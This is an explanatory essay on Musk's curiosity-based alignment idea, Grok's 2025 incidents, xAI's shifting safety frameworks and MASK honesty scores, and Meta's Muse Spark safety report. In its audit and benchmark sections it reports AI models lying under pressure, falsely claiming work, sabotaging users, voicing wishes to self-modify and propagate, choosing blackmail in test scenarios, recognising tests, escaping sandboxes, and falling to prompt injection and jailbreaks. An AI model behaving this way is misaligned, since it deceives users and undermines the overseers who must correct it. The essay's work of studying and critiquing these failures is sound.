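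The second answer is better. Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the sun's energy, so an AI that had spread through the solar system could leave Earth alone and lose almost nothing. But while the AI is still on Earth, people own the power stations and chip factories it needs and might try to switch it off, so it would gain much more by removing them. Even later, losing a little energy would be a reason not to spare Earth, unless the AI had a stronger reason to spare it.

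Curiosity may also run out. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to other experiments, including one that measured how long rats would swim before drowning. Musk thinks a curious AI would want to find out where humanity is going, but Mowshowitz observes that this question is easiest to answer if humanity is going nowhere.

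### The zoo and the laboratory

Even if an AI always found people interesting, the fourth step would not follow. Alexander objects that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this rarely ends well for the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity happy and half miserable to compare them. It might also learn what it wanted from a few thousand dissections and then switch to simulations.

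When Patel compared humanity's future with chimpanzees' situation today, Musk replied that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen to set up protected zones for them. This is true, though chimpanzees are still endangered because people cut down their forests and hunt them. Scientists' interest in chimpanzees did not protect them either. American researchers infected them with hepatitis for decades because their bodies are so similar to ours. The US National Institutes of Health closed its chimpanzee research programme in 2015, partly because people objected to how it treated the animals and partly because scientists had found other methods.

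A zoo is kinder than a laboratory, but it can preserve a species without preserving most of its members. An AI that kept only 100,000 people alive, in comfortable enclosures, would have saved humanity from extinction even though more than 99.99% of people alive today had died. It would probably also decide which survivors could have children, as zoos do. In these cases people depend on somebody caring about their welfare, which Musk leaves out of his argument. He comes close to adding it when he tells Patel that he will emphasise to Grok that humanity is "your daddy", but that is a second value that does not follow from curiosity.

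Musk accepts much of this. He told Patel that people would not be in charge of something vastly more intelligent than they are, and that the future might at best resemble Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people live pleasantly alongside much cleverer machines. He said that he was "very pro-human", but also that it would be good if intelligence continued, "ideally" including the human kind. His hopeful scenario is one of the outcomes that alignment researchers are trying to avoid, because people would permanently lose control over the future. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would probably be good for humanity, and that he would like to be alive to see it even if it was not. Fortune reported the remark in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (2025).

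Alexander suggests it would be safer for Musk to build an AI that follows orders before making it curious. Musk could then order it to be as curious as possible, and tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. If he makes it curious first, he may not be able to change his mind. This approach only works while the AI obeys, and it gives great power to the person who issues the orders. At the OpenAI trial, the judge said she suspected that a number of people did not want to "put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands".

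### What honesty can do

Musk's slogan is much easier to defend if it means that an AI should not deceive people, and most alignment researchers would agree with that. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic made honesty one of three aims for an AI assistant, with helpfulness and harmlessness. In its framework, xAI lists training against deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, among its protections against loss of control. It also says it measures how prone its models are to both.

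An honest AI is easier to supervise, whether or not it finds people interesting. If an agent carries out 10,000 tasks a day and does something harmful in 50 of them, supervisors who check 100 tasks at random will find about one harmful task every two days. If the agent reports nine out of ten of the harmful tasks itself, they will learn of about 45 a day. An honest AI could also warn people about its own goals before it became too powerful to correct.

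Alexander thinks Musk's plan would fail, but he likes other things about it. He finds it "creepy" that companies program the morals of one place and time into their models, since this could prevent moral progress. Musk also worries about the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's evil double in the Super Mario games. The idea is that training an AI to be good also teaches it exactly what being bad involves, so a small disturbance could turn it into its opposite. Alexander thinks there is little evidence for this. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and it refused when he tried to get it to praise Hitler.

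### Who decides what is true

Musk's question about whose morality an AI should have also applies to truth. Experiments can often settle questions in physics, but in politics and history, developers choose which texts a model is trained on, and people working for them often rate its answers. Owain Evans and colleagues proposed public standards for truthful AI in *Truthful AI* (2021) but warned that political interests could capture whatever body judged the answers and use it for censorship and propaganda.

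At xAI, Musk himself does much of the judging of whether Grok's answers are true, often publicly. In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this "objectively false", accused Grok of parroting the established media and said he was working on it. A few days later he announced a plan to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and correct its errors, and then to train Grok on the result. Careful correction would help if Grok had absorbed errors from its sources, but a model that corrects its own training data is likely to keep the mistakes it cannot detect, and somebody at xAI still has to decide which changes count as corrections.

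Hong (2026) describes a similar plan in *'It will inherit your thoughts'*. Musk told SpaceX's employees in August 2026 that Grok would train on the "sum total" of the company's information, and asked them to think of themselves as its parents. Their work should teach Grok a lot about rockets, where answers can be checked against reality, but what it would teach Grok about politics is less clear.

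### Grok in 2025

Four episodes in 2025 give some idea of how xAI pursued truth in practice. In February, within days of Grok 3's release, users asked it who spread the most misinformation and read the reasoning it displayed. The United Nations University's *Grok 3’s Brush with Censorship* explains that this reasoning mentioned an instruction not to name Musk or Donald Trump. The instruction was in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation, and it told Grok to ignore all sources saying that either man spread misinformation.

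Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change and said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture" had made it without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out. xAI deserves some credit for letting users see the prompt. When Nolan's magazine, *Fortune*, asked Grok, it answered that Musk does amplify disinformation, which one would not expect from a chatbot built only to flatter its owner.

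On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The claim that white South Africans are victims of genocide is false, but Musk, who grew up there, has promoted it. xAI said that somebody, whom it did not name, had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, which xAI said breached its policies and values. The company promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Both explanations may be true, but that would mean that twice in three months an employee acting alone was able to change what Grok told the public, and both changes favoured opinions that Musk holds.

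The antisemitic posts of July had a different cause. xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made baseless accusations against Jews. Musk said it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had restored old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it copied extremist users. xAI removed the old code and said the underlying model was not at fault.

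Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the episode in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on AI and extinction. They think that it went wrong because nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires, and that training an AI for truth does not make it care about truth. According to xAI, Grok was partly following its instructions, which makes the case less clear-cut than they suggest. But even on that account, a few sentences about tone overrode whatever concern for truth Grok's training had produced.

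Grok 4 came out the day after those posts. Users who asked for its opinion on immigration, abortion or the war in Gaza noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. In one widely repeated test, the programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok looked up what Musk had written and replied "Israel". Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told it to look up Musk's views.

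xAI explained that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that since xAI had made it, it should find out what xAI or Musk had said and agree with them. This is plausible, and does not require anyone at the company to have planned it. It also shows how little a commitment to truth helps with such a question, since no experiment can tell Grok which side to support. xAI changed the prompt so that Grok would rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, the company or earlier versions of itself. That should discourage the searches, but Grok's own analysis still comes from training that xAI designs.

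## xAI's written safety rules and its safety record

In August 2025, Musk's company xAI wrote that it would release a model only if the model lied on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a test designed to elicit lies from AI systems. By the following summer, xAI had removed this limit from its published rules, along with its only other numerical limit, which concerned questions about biological and chemical weapons.

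xAI's owner and name changed in the same period. It had merged with X, Musk's social network, in 2025. SpaceX acquired the combined company in February 2026 and went public in June, Park (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. The AI company became SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and by October SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) used yet another name. Musk runs the whole group, so the people who write Grok's safety rules, sell Grok and run the network where it posts all answer to him.

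### Three versions of the rules

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, covers malicious use, in which people use Grok to do harm, and loss of control. In December came xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which xAI said complied with California's Senate Bill 53. Most of the text is the same. xAI copied it so closely that a footnote and a page number from the old document ended up in the middle of a sentence about a biology test. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, is a real rewrite and borrows much of its vocabulary from the European Union's Code of Practice.

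| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on lying | Under 1 in 2 on MASK | Same | No figure |
| Limit on answering restricted biology and chemistry questions | Under 1 in 20 | Same | No figure |
| Main risks | Malicious use; loss of control | Same | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| What counts as a catastrophe | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | California's definition, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries | No figure |
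| Tests named | Six | Same six | None |
| Who might steal the model | Criminals and other non-state groups | Same | Also insiders and state-sponsored groups |
| Exact loss-of-control scenarios | "Speculative" | "Speculative" | "Speculative" |

Several of the changes are improvements. xAI now lists harmful manipulation, the use of a highly persuasive model to cause large-scale harm, as one of its four main risks. It must do a full risk assessment at least once a year. Before a public release, it must also decide that the risks are acceptable, both individually and together, with a margin of safety. In 2025 it had given itself more discretion, writing that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks shown by a particular test.

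xAI is also franker about hacking. In both 2025 versions it wrote that its models were worse at cyberattacks than a human professional, so it relied on their general training and instructions to refuse criminal requests. In June 2026 it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help with planning attacks and exploiting weaknesses.

But outsiders can no longer tell what result would stop a release. In the June text, xAI refers to "risk tiers" and thresholds but gives no values for them. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, nevertheless places the model below the framework's safety thresholds for knowledge that could help someone make weapons. xAI may have private figures, and it has some reason not to tell weapon-makers exactly what would worry it. However, if the thresholds are secret, nobody outside the company can check whether its models stay below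 them.

The June text also drops a written promise to employees. The 2025 versions let them report breaches of the framework anonymously and offered protection from retaliation. The June text still lists employees among the people who may raise an incident, and California's law gives some of them protection.

All three versions contain the same passage on loss of control, in which xAI calls exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify" and gives the example of a superintelligence that escapes its developers and wreaks havoc. This is partly fair, because nobody can predict exactly how such an escape would happen. But OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment within weeks of the June text taking effect. On this subject, xAI's official rules sound more like LeCun than like Musk. xAI doesn't commit any money, staff or computing power to alignment in any of the three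 versions.

### How MASK measures lying

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* to separate honesty from accuracy. A model that repeats a mistake it believes is wrong, but it is not lying. The test has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public, and each works like this:

1. The researchers give the model a reason to say something false. They might, for instance, ask it to write a press statement for an official who wants poverty to look lower than it was.
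2. In separate conversations they ask about the same fact neutrally, three times over. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.
3. Another language model works out which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares them.

The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. Suppose a model gives that figure whenever the researchers ask neutrally. If it then writes 5% in the press statement, that counts as a lie. If it writes a vague statement with no figure, the researchers record an evasion, not a lie. A model that gives 9% both when asked neutrally and in the statement is honest but wrong.

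The method seems fairly reliable. People who checked 150 examples by hand agreed with the automatic verdict 86% of the time. The researchers also asked one model, GPT-4o, whether its earlier answers had been lies, and its replies matched their verdicts in 84% of cases.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate about facts but tended to lie more, which is evidence against Huang's claim that AI becomes safer as it becomes more capable. Of the ten models whose scores Ren and colleagues list, xAI's Grok 2 lied most often, on 63% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, on 27%. Only Grok 2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 were above 50%, so xAI's limit would have ruled out only those two.

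*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, published by AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors AI companies' safety practices, objects to the choice of test as well as the number. It argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model could give the correct poverty rate under pressure and still try to copy itself to another company's computers. xAI chose MASK on the grounds that a tendency to deceive may make loss of control more likely. It also pointed out that realistic tests are hard to build, because a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. Both points are reasonable and justify measuring honesty, but they don't justify using one honesty score as the only numerical condition for deciding whether people might lose control of a model.

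### What the two limits allowed

A limit of 1 in 2 is weaker than it sounds, because evasions help a model to pass. Suppose a model takes the 1,000 public questions with these results:

- It lies on 499.
- It evades the question, or has no consistent belief, on 400.
- It sticks to what it believes on 101.

Its score is 49.9%, so xAI could release it. Yet it lied on 83% of the 600 questions where it had a belief and gave a definite answer. The split is invented, but evasion is common in practice. Among the models for which Ren and colleagues showed a breakdown, none was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases.

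The test consists of situations chosen to produce lies, so such a model would not necessarily lie in half of its everyday conversations. But people also use chatbots to write press statements and sales pitches, where a false sentence may help the user and mislead other people.

xAI's other limit concerned a private set of biology and chemistry questions that it had written with SecureBio, a biosecurity group. The restricted ones covered matters such as obtaining dangerous pathogens or getting round controls on laboratory supplies. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of them. Someone who asked 100 restricted questions would therefore get fewer than five answers, though one of those might be the answer that mattered.

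The framework did not specify whether the limit applied when people tried to get round the safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the filter that screens incoming questions missed 3% of the restricted biology questions. When attackers added instructions meant to fool it, it missed 20%, four times the limit. The model might still have refused some of the questions that got through, so the rates at which it answered them, which xAI had promised to keep down, may have been lower.

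Newer versions of Grok would probably stay within the limit that xAI removed. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model, with all its safeguards on, correctly refused about 98% of dangerous biology questions and 97% of dangerous chemistry questions. The card for Grok 4.6 reports 100% for both. The question sets differ, but these results make it unlikely that xAI removed the limit because Grok was about to break it.

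### Grok's scores for honesty

xAI published its first score under the new limit in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), issued on the same day as the August framework. Later scores appear in the cards already mentioned and in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, in the version on the forum LessWrong, has the one for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model.

| Model | Card | Share of answers that were lies | Test |
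|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning first | November 2025 | 49% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, answering directly | November 2025 | 46% | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

xAI broke its limit almost at once. It announced Grok Code Fast 1 the week after publishing the framework, with a score more than 20 points too high, and did not directly acknowledge the breach. It wrote that the model was less capable of helping with weapons than Grok 4. It also said that the result posed no serious concern, because it did not expect many people to use a coding model as a general assistant.

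Programmers rely on a coding model's reports about its own work, and a model that lies under pressure might report a fix it never made. That risk exists even though few people will ask a coding model about poverty. xAI could perhaps have used its exception for releases whose benefits outweigh a risk, but it did not give that reason.

Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point when it reasoned before answering. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of possible ones, chance alone can move a score by about three points in either direction, so the true rate could easily have been above 50%. xAI wrote in the card that honesty training "drops the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies", although the rate had risen from 43% for Grok 4. It made a similar claim about sycophancy, which had risen from 7% to at least 19%. xAI may have meant that both rates would have been higher without the training, but it gave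 no figures for a version without it.

xAI's main remedy for deception in Grok 4 was an instruction in the system prompt not to deceive people. Ren and colleagues had already tried something similar on two older models. It improved their honesty by 12% and 9%, but the models still told many lies.

The very low scores of 2026 come from a different scoring method, MASK-Rectified, in which xAI does not count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. This exemption is sensible when somebody asks for a villain's speech in a play, but Ren and colleagues had tried to exclude obvious role-play and silly examples from the test. They wanted situations in which the output could deceive a real audience.

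The score therefore depends heavily on how xAI grades responses like the official's press statement. A model may write the statement as the official's words rather than its own, but a newspaper that prints the false figure will still mislead its readers. xAI did not publish results under the original grading method for Grok 4.5 or 4.6, so the published scores don't show how much of the fall from 27% to under 2% came from better behaviour. xAI also stopped treating the score as a condition for release, calling it "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

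Another xAI test, closer to the danger in coding, checks whether an agent falsely claims to have edited a file, fixed a bug or run a command. In the Grok 4.5 card, 84% of Grok's reports were entirely true, compared with 59% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 38% for GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. This is a good result on a useful question, but about one in six of Grok's reports still contained something false, and xAI designed and ran the test itself.

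### A late first report

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. An adviser to the company, Dan Hendrycks, who is also one of the designers of MASK, said at the time that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published the results on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

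Outsiders had good reason to want the results. xAI called Grok 4's expert-level knowledge of biology its area of highest concern. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, Grok 4 answered between 60% and 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI has since cautioned that such figures probably underrate people who specialise in a question's exact topic. It had also put filters on Grok to block help with biological weapons, and it judged the overall risk to be low, but the public could not examine that judgement for six weeks. The card describes the versions of Grok 4 that customers were using in August, so it does not establish how the model behaved at release.

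xAI soon became quicker. It dated xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) 19 September, and it published the card for Grok 4.1 together with the model, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*.

In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI also corrected a mistake. It had reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests in six languages, but it had run only the English ones. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it did not. xAI deserves credit for disclosing the error, which it could probably have corrected without telling anyone, but the earlier claim had stood for three months.

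xAI's card for Grok 4.5 was late again, though by less. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Musk launched the model on 8 July 2026 and called it "maximally truth-seeking". The card is dated 14 July. The six-day gap does not prove that xAI broke California's reporting rule, because a company can publish the required information in another document.

### From an alignment audit to a list of strengths

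The most informative card is the one for Grok 4.20, from April 2026. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to test for deception and scheming. It also ran its own automated alignment audit, in which a program put Grok in detailed scenarios that might provoke bad behaviour and counted how often Grok behaved badly.

Some tendencies had improved. Grok 4.20 acted against its user in 14% of the sabotage scenarios, down from 23% for Grok 4, and against xAI in 4%, down from 12%. Some of these scenarios involved wrongdoing, such as deliberately flooding a village, which many people would want an AI to resist. But an AI that decides for itself when to work against the people in charge is harder to control, even if its reasons are good at first.

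Other results were worse. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32% of scenarios, twice as often as Grok 4. xAI said this was a side effect of making the model better at following instructions. That is plausible, and it shows a problem with relying on obedience for safety, since an obedient model also follows bad instructions.

xAI's commentary was again kinder than its figures. On a test in which attackers plant malicious instructions among the material an agent reads, attacks succeeded 33% of the time. The rate had been 2% for Grok 4 and at most 5% for Grok 4.1. xAI may have changed how it ran the test, so the figures may not be strictly comparable. But the Grok 4.20 card omits the older numbers and repeats, word for word, an earlier sentence about how greatly safety training had improved Grok's resistance to attack.

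When asked during the audit what it would do without any duties or constraints, Grok said it wanted to explore the universe, which bears on Musk's hopes for a curious AI. It also said it wanted to modify itself, increase its own intelligence and propagate itself. This answer is weak evidence of what Grok would do, because it may be repeating science fiction from its training data. Still, researchers expect roughly these aims from an AI that seeks power, and xAI published the answer without further comment.

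The cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 contain no such audit. xAI writes in both that their main purpose is to describe the model's capabilities, and most of their pages compare Grok with rivals at coding, office work and engineering. Both contain little related to loss of control beyond the scores for honesty and sycophancy. The Grok 4.5 card also includes the test for false reports and one for political bias.

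Both cards also present Grok's ability to help build its successors as a selling point. In one trial, an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours looking for ways to make itself run faster, and it had to show real gains before proposing a change. It tried 297 changes and proposed seven, three of which are now in use. The gains were small, about 1.5% and 3% for two stages of the work. This is far from an AI redesigning itself. But Amodei and Altman treat AI that improves AI as a main reason for limits on development, while xAI does not list it among the four main risks in its framework.

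Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September 2026. Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that the company said it had set records for blocking malicious requests on two tests, one for biology and one for hacking. The hacking test, HackerBench, is xAI's own. Grok 4.5 had complied with 7.8% of harmful or borderline requests on it, against 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 23% for Claude Opus 4.8. A company can learn a lot from its own tests, but it chooses which requests go into them and which answers count as harmful.

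The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but the cards show that somebody there writes the tests, trains Grok to refuse, and corrects mistakes in earlier cards. It isn't clear from the cards how many people do this work or whether they can delay a release. In all three frameworks, xAI promises to appoint "risk owners" for particular dangers, but it doesn't name them or state that they have the power to stop a launch.

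### Sexual images of real people

Grok's worst scandal involved sexual images, not weapons or an escaped AI. In late December 2025 and January 2026, X users had Grok turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into such images. Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

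Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), updated on 22 January, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". The group, an American nonprofit that reviews media for children, tested the app, the website and Grok's account on X. App stores offered Grok to teenagers, but the group said xAI's age checks were poor and its moderation was failing.

New Mexico has since sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children there and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff. New Mexico still has to prove these allegations. If staff did warn the company, people at xAI had seen the danger and could not get it fixed, which would be more serious than a failure to test.

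xAI's written rules gave little protection here. Its numerical limits at the time applied only to lying and to restricted questions about biology and chemistry, so Grok could meet both and still undress a stranger. xAI had reported as early as August 2025 that it filtered out requests for sexual material involving children. In the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 it reports that the models complied with none of its test requests for such material. But the Grok 4.6 card describes a model that produces only text, and a perfect score for that model is no evidence about the safety of xAI's image generator.

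## Late, thin and missing safety reports at Meta, Google and OpenAI

xAI was not the first American company to release a powerful model without a safety report in 2025. Google and OpenAI had both done so that spring, although their leaders talk about AI risk much more than Zuckerberg does. Meta published little about the dangers of its models that year, but in April 2026 it issued a 158-page report on a single one.

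### Meta's rules for dangerous models

Meta's first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework of 3 February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It classed a model as "critical", the highest risk level, if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning an attacker could not cause it without the model. Meta wrote that it would stop developing a critical model, and not release a high-risk one, until it had reduced the danger.

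Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced these rules on 7 April 2026 and added loss of control. The main question is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which is a lower bar than uniquely enabling one. A model that let a skilled chemist finish a weapon in a month instead of a year would contribute substantially, but it would not uniquely enable the attack, since the chemist could have managed alone.

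Meta also softened its response to models that reach its risk thresholds. It changed the instruction for critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the one for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference may be small, because both versions let Meta go ahead once its safeguards had reduced the risk. But Meta has removed an order to stop, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue. Its security rules are also oddly weaker for critical models than for high-risk ones. Meta promises to protect the weights of a critical model only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a condition it doesn't attach to high-risk models.

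Two people can approve a release: the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Wang supervises the director and also leads the development of the models. Meta promises the director enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" work on risk. That promise, which includes no figure, is the closest the framework comes to discussing alignment spending.

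### How Meta tests for loss of control

Meta counts something as loss of control only if people cannot feasibly regain control of the system. OpenAI's escaped agents would not qualify, because the company got them back under control. Instead of predicting how a disaster would unfold, Meta looks for the failure of two protections against one: its ability to test a model before release and its ability to monitor the model afterwards. The assessment has three stages:

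1. Meta checks for basic abilities. Can the model finish software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more? Can it carry out a second, conflicting task without spoiling its main one?
2. If so, Meta sets harder tests. These include the work of a senior research engineer, and recognising a test and changing behaviour without getting caught.
3. If the results suggest that the model could contribute substantially to a loss of control, Meta analyses it further and decides whether the risk is high or critical.

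This is much more concrete than the framework from xAI, which calls exact scenarios "speculative". But Meta has not set thresholds for escape from containment, such as a model copying its own weights to another computer. It lists this among the dangers that need more research first. OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox three months later, and by August a Meta model was among those that had hacked other companies. Meta promises in the framework to update a model's safety report promptly after a major incident, and hacking another company seems to be one.

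The framework also gives example limits for bad behaviour by capable models. A model should score at least 40% on MASK, the honesty test that xAI used. If Meta scores it as the test's designers do, counting everything except a lie as honest, a model could lie on 60% of the questions and still pass, which is looser than xAI's abandoned limit of 50%. A model should also score no more than 50% on Agentic Misalignment, a test that Anthropic published in 2025. The test places an AI agent in a fictional company. In one scenario, the agent learns that an executive plans to replace it and has the chance to blackmail him.

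### Muse Spark beside Claude Opus 4.6

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI division, on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the safety report the same day, but Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, says the report came out the following week. The 28 April version of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers dangerous abilities, resistance to attack and general behaviour.

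Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (February 2026) is a useful comparison because Meta chose that model as one of its three main yardsticks.

| | Muse Spark | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | About a week after release | On release |
| Severe risks tested | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; autonomous AI research; sabotage |
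| Outside testers include | Apollo Research; an external red team | Apollo Research; the UK AI Security Institute |
| Hacking puzzles solved at the first try (Cybench) | 65.4% | 93.0% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 89.1% | 83.4% |
| Harmful actions (Agentic Misalignment) | 47.7% | 0% |
| Successful attacks using planted instructions (AgentDojo) | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Release decision | Released in the Meta AI assistant after safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" | Released under AI Safety Level 3, one of Anthropic's stricter sets of protections |

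Claude's hacking score comes from Anthropic and covers 37 of the 40 puzzles. Meta ran the other three tests on both models.

Meta's report is detailed. Before adding safeguards, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would substantially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, so it rated the model high-risk. It then added filters, monitoring and training to refuse dangerous requests. In one biology test, the finished assistant refused or safely answered 98% of the requests, well above the framework's example minimum of 80%. GPT-5.4 did so for 75% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 59%. The comparison favors Meta, however, because Meta tested its own finished product against the versions that rivals sell to developers, which may lack the safeguards in their consumer apps.

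Meta used increasingly hard tests of hacking ability. Its framework calls for realistic attack scenarios once a model has a 75% chance of solving simple puzzles in at least one of ten tries. This trigger is sensitive, because a model with only a 13% chance of solving a puzzle on each try has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten. On Cybench, Muse Spark did much better than the trigger requires, but it solved none of the ten scenarios in a harder test, and Meta rated the risk moderate or lower.

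The Agentic Misalignment score is harder to accept. Muse Spark scored 2.3 points below Meta's limit of 50%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude took no harmful actions. Meta writes that its model's tendencies towards self-preservation remain "within acceptable thresholds". The result was less urgent in April because Muse Spark was mainly a chatbot, and the scenarios are artificial. But under that limit, a company can release an agent that chooses something like blackmail in almost half of the scenarios.

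Apollo Research, a safety laboratory that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, so Meta investigated. Muse Spark voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public tests, but in only 2.0% of those from Meta's own. Meta found signs that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. Meta deserves credit for putting Apollo's finding in the report's opening summary.

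Anthropic had a similar problem. According to its card, Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model recognised tests so often that the results would have shown little without much more work. Anthropic's automated tests of research ability had also become too easy, so it relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's decision therefore depended on judgement in places where Meta could still cite a test its model had failed, partly because Claude was more capable.

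Meta's largest omission concerns everyday harm. It tested the Meta AI assistant against its content rules in many languages and categories, but summarized the results without giving the numbers. Meta is under investigation over its chatbots' conversations with children, so those numbers might interest the public more than many of the ones it published.

### Checking Zuckerberg's claims

The Muse Spark report supports Zuckerberg's claim that Meta brings in independent evaluators. In addition to Apollo, Meta used an outside red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The team found a handful of ways around the model's safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch.

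However, Meta's own scientists, not outsiders, ran PropensityBench, which the University of Maryland developed with the company Scale AI, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Scale's independence from Meta is also doubtful. Wang founded it, and Meta hired him as part of a $14.3 billion investment in Scale, according to the Miami Herald. Scale also built FORTRESS, which Meta describes in the report as a third-party benchmark.

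The April framework calls for outside experts only "where appropriate" and does not give them power to delay a release. In the August essay, Zuckerberg gave Meta's independent directors the job of approving release criteria but did not mention outside evaluators. The directors are a stronger check than the April framework provided, but they need good evidence to judge a release, and much of it will come from the staff who want to launch the model.

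His other claim was that Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safer. The Muse Spark report supports this too, perhaps more than Meta intended. In April, the month in which Meta put off the agent, it measured how well Muse Spark would cope with work that involved people's private accounts:

- Instructions planted in material that the model read hijacked it in 11.7% of attacks, compared with 3% or less for the three main rivals.
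- It disclosed 78.3% of users' personal details in at least one inappropriate context. Claude did slightly worse, at 82.9%, while GPT-5.4 disclosed only 5.1%.

Meta wrote that most of the attacks did not apply yet, because the assistant could not use people's other apps. An agent that reads email would face them immediately, so Meta had a good reason to wait. The privacy result also means Meta knew of a weakness five months before the launch and the privacy mishaps that followed it. In the April report, Meta promised further reports if it used the model in a substantially different setting, and someone's email inbox seems to be such a setting.

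Meta was also late in opening Muse Spark to outside developers, but the Miami Herald reports that the only stated causes were bugs and infrastructure problems, not safety concerns.

### The later Muse models

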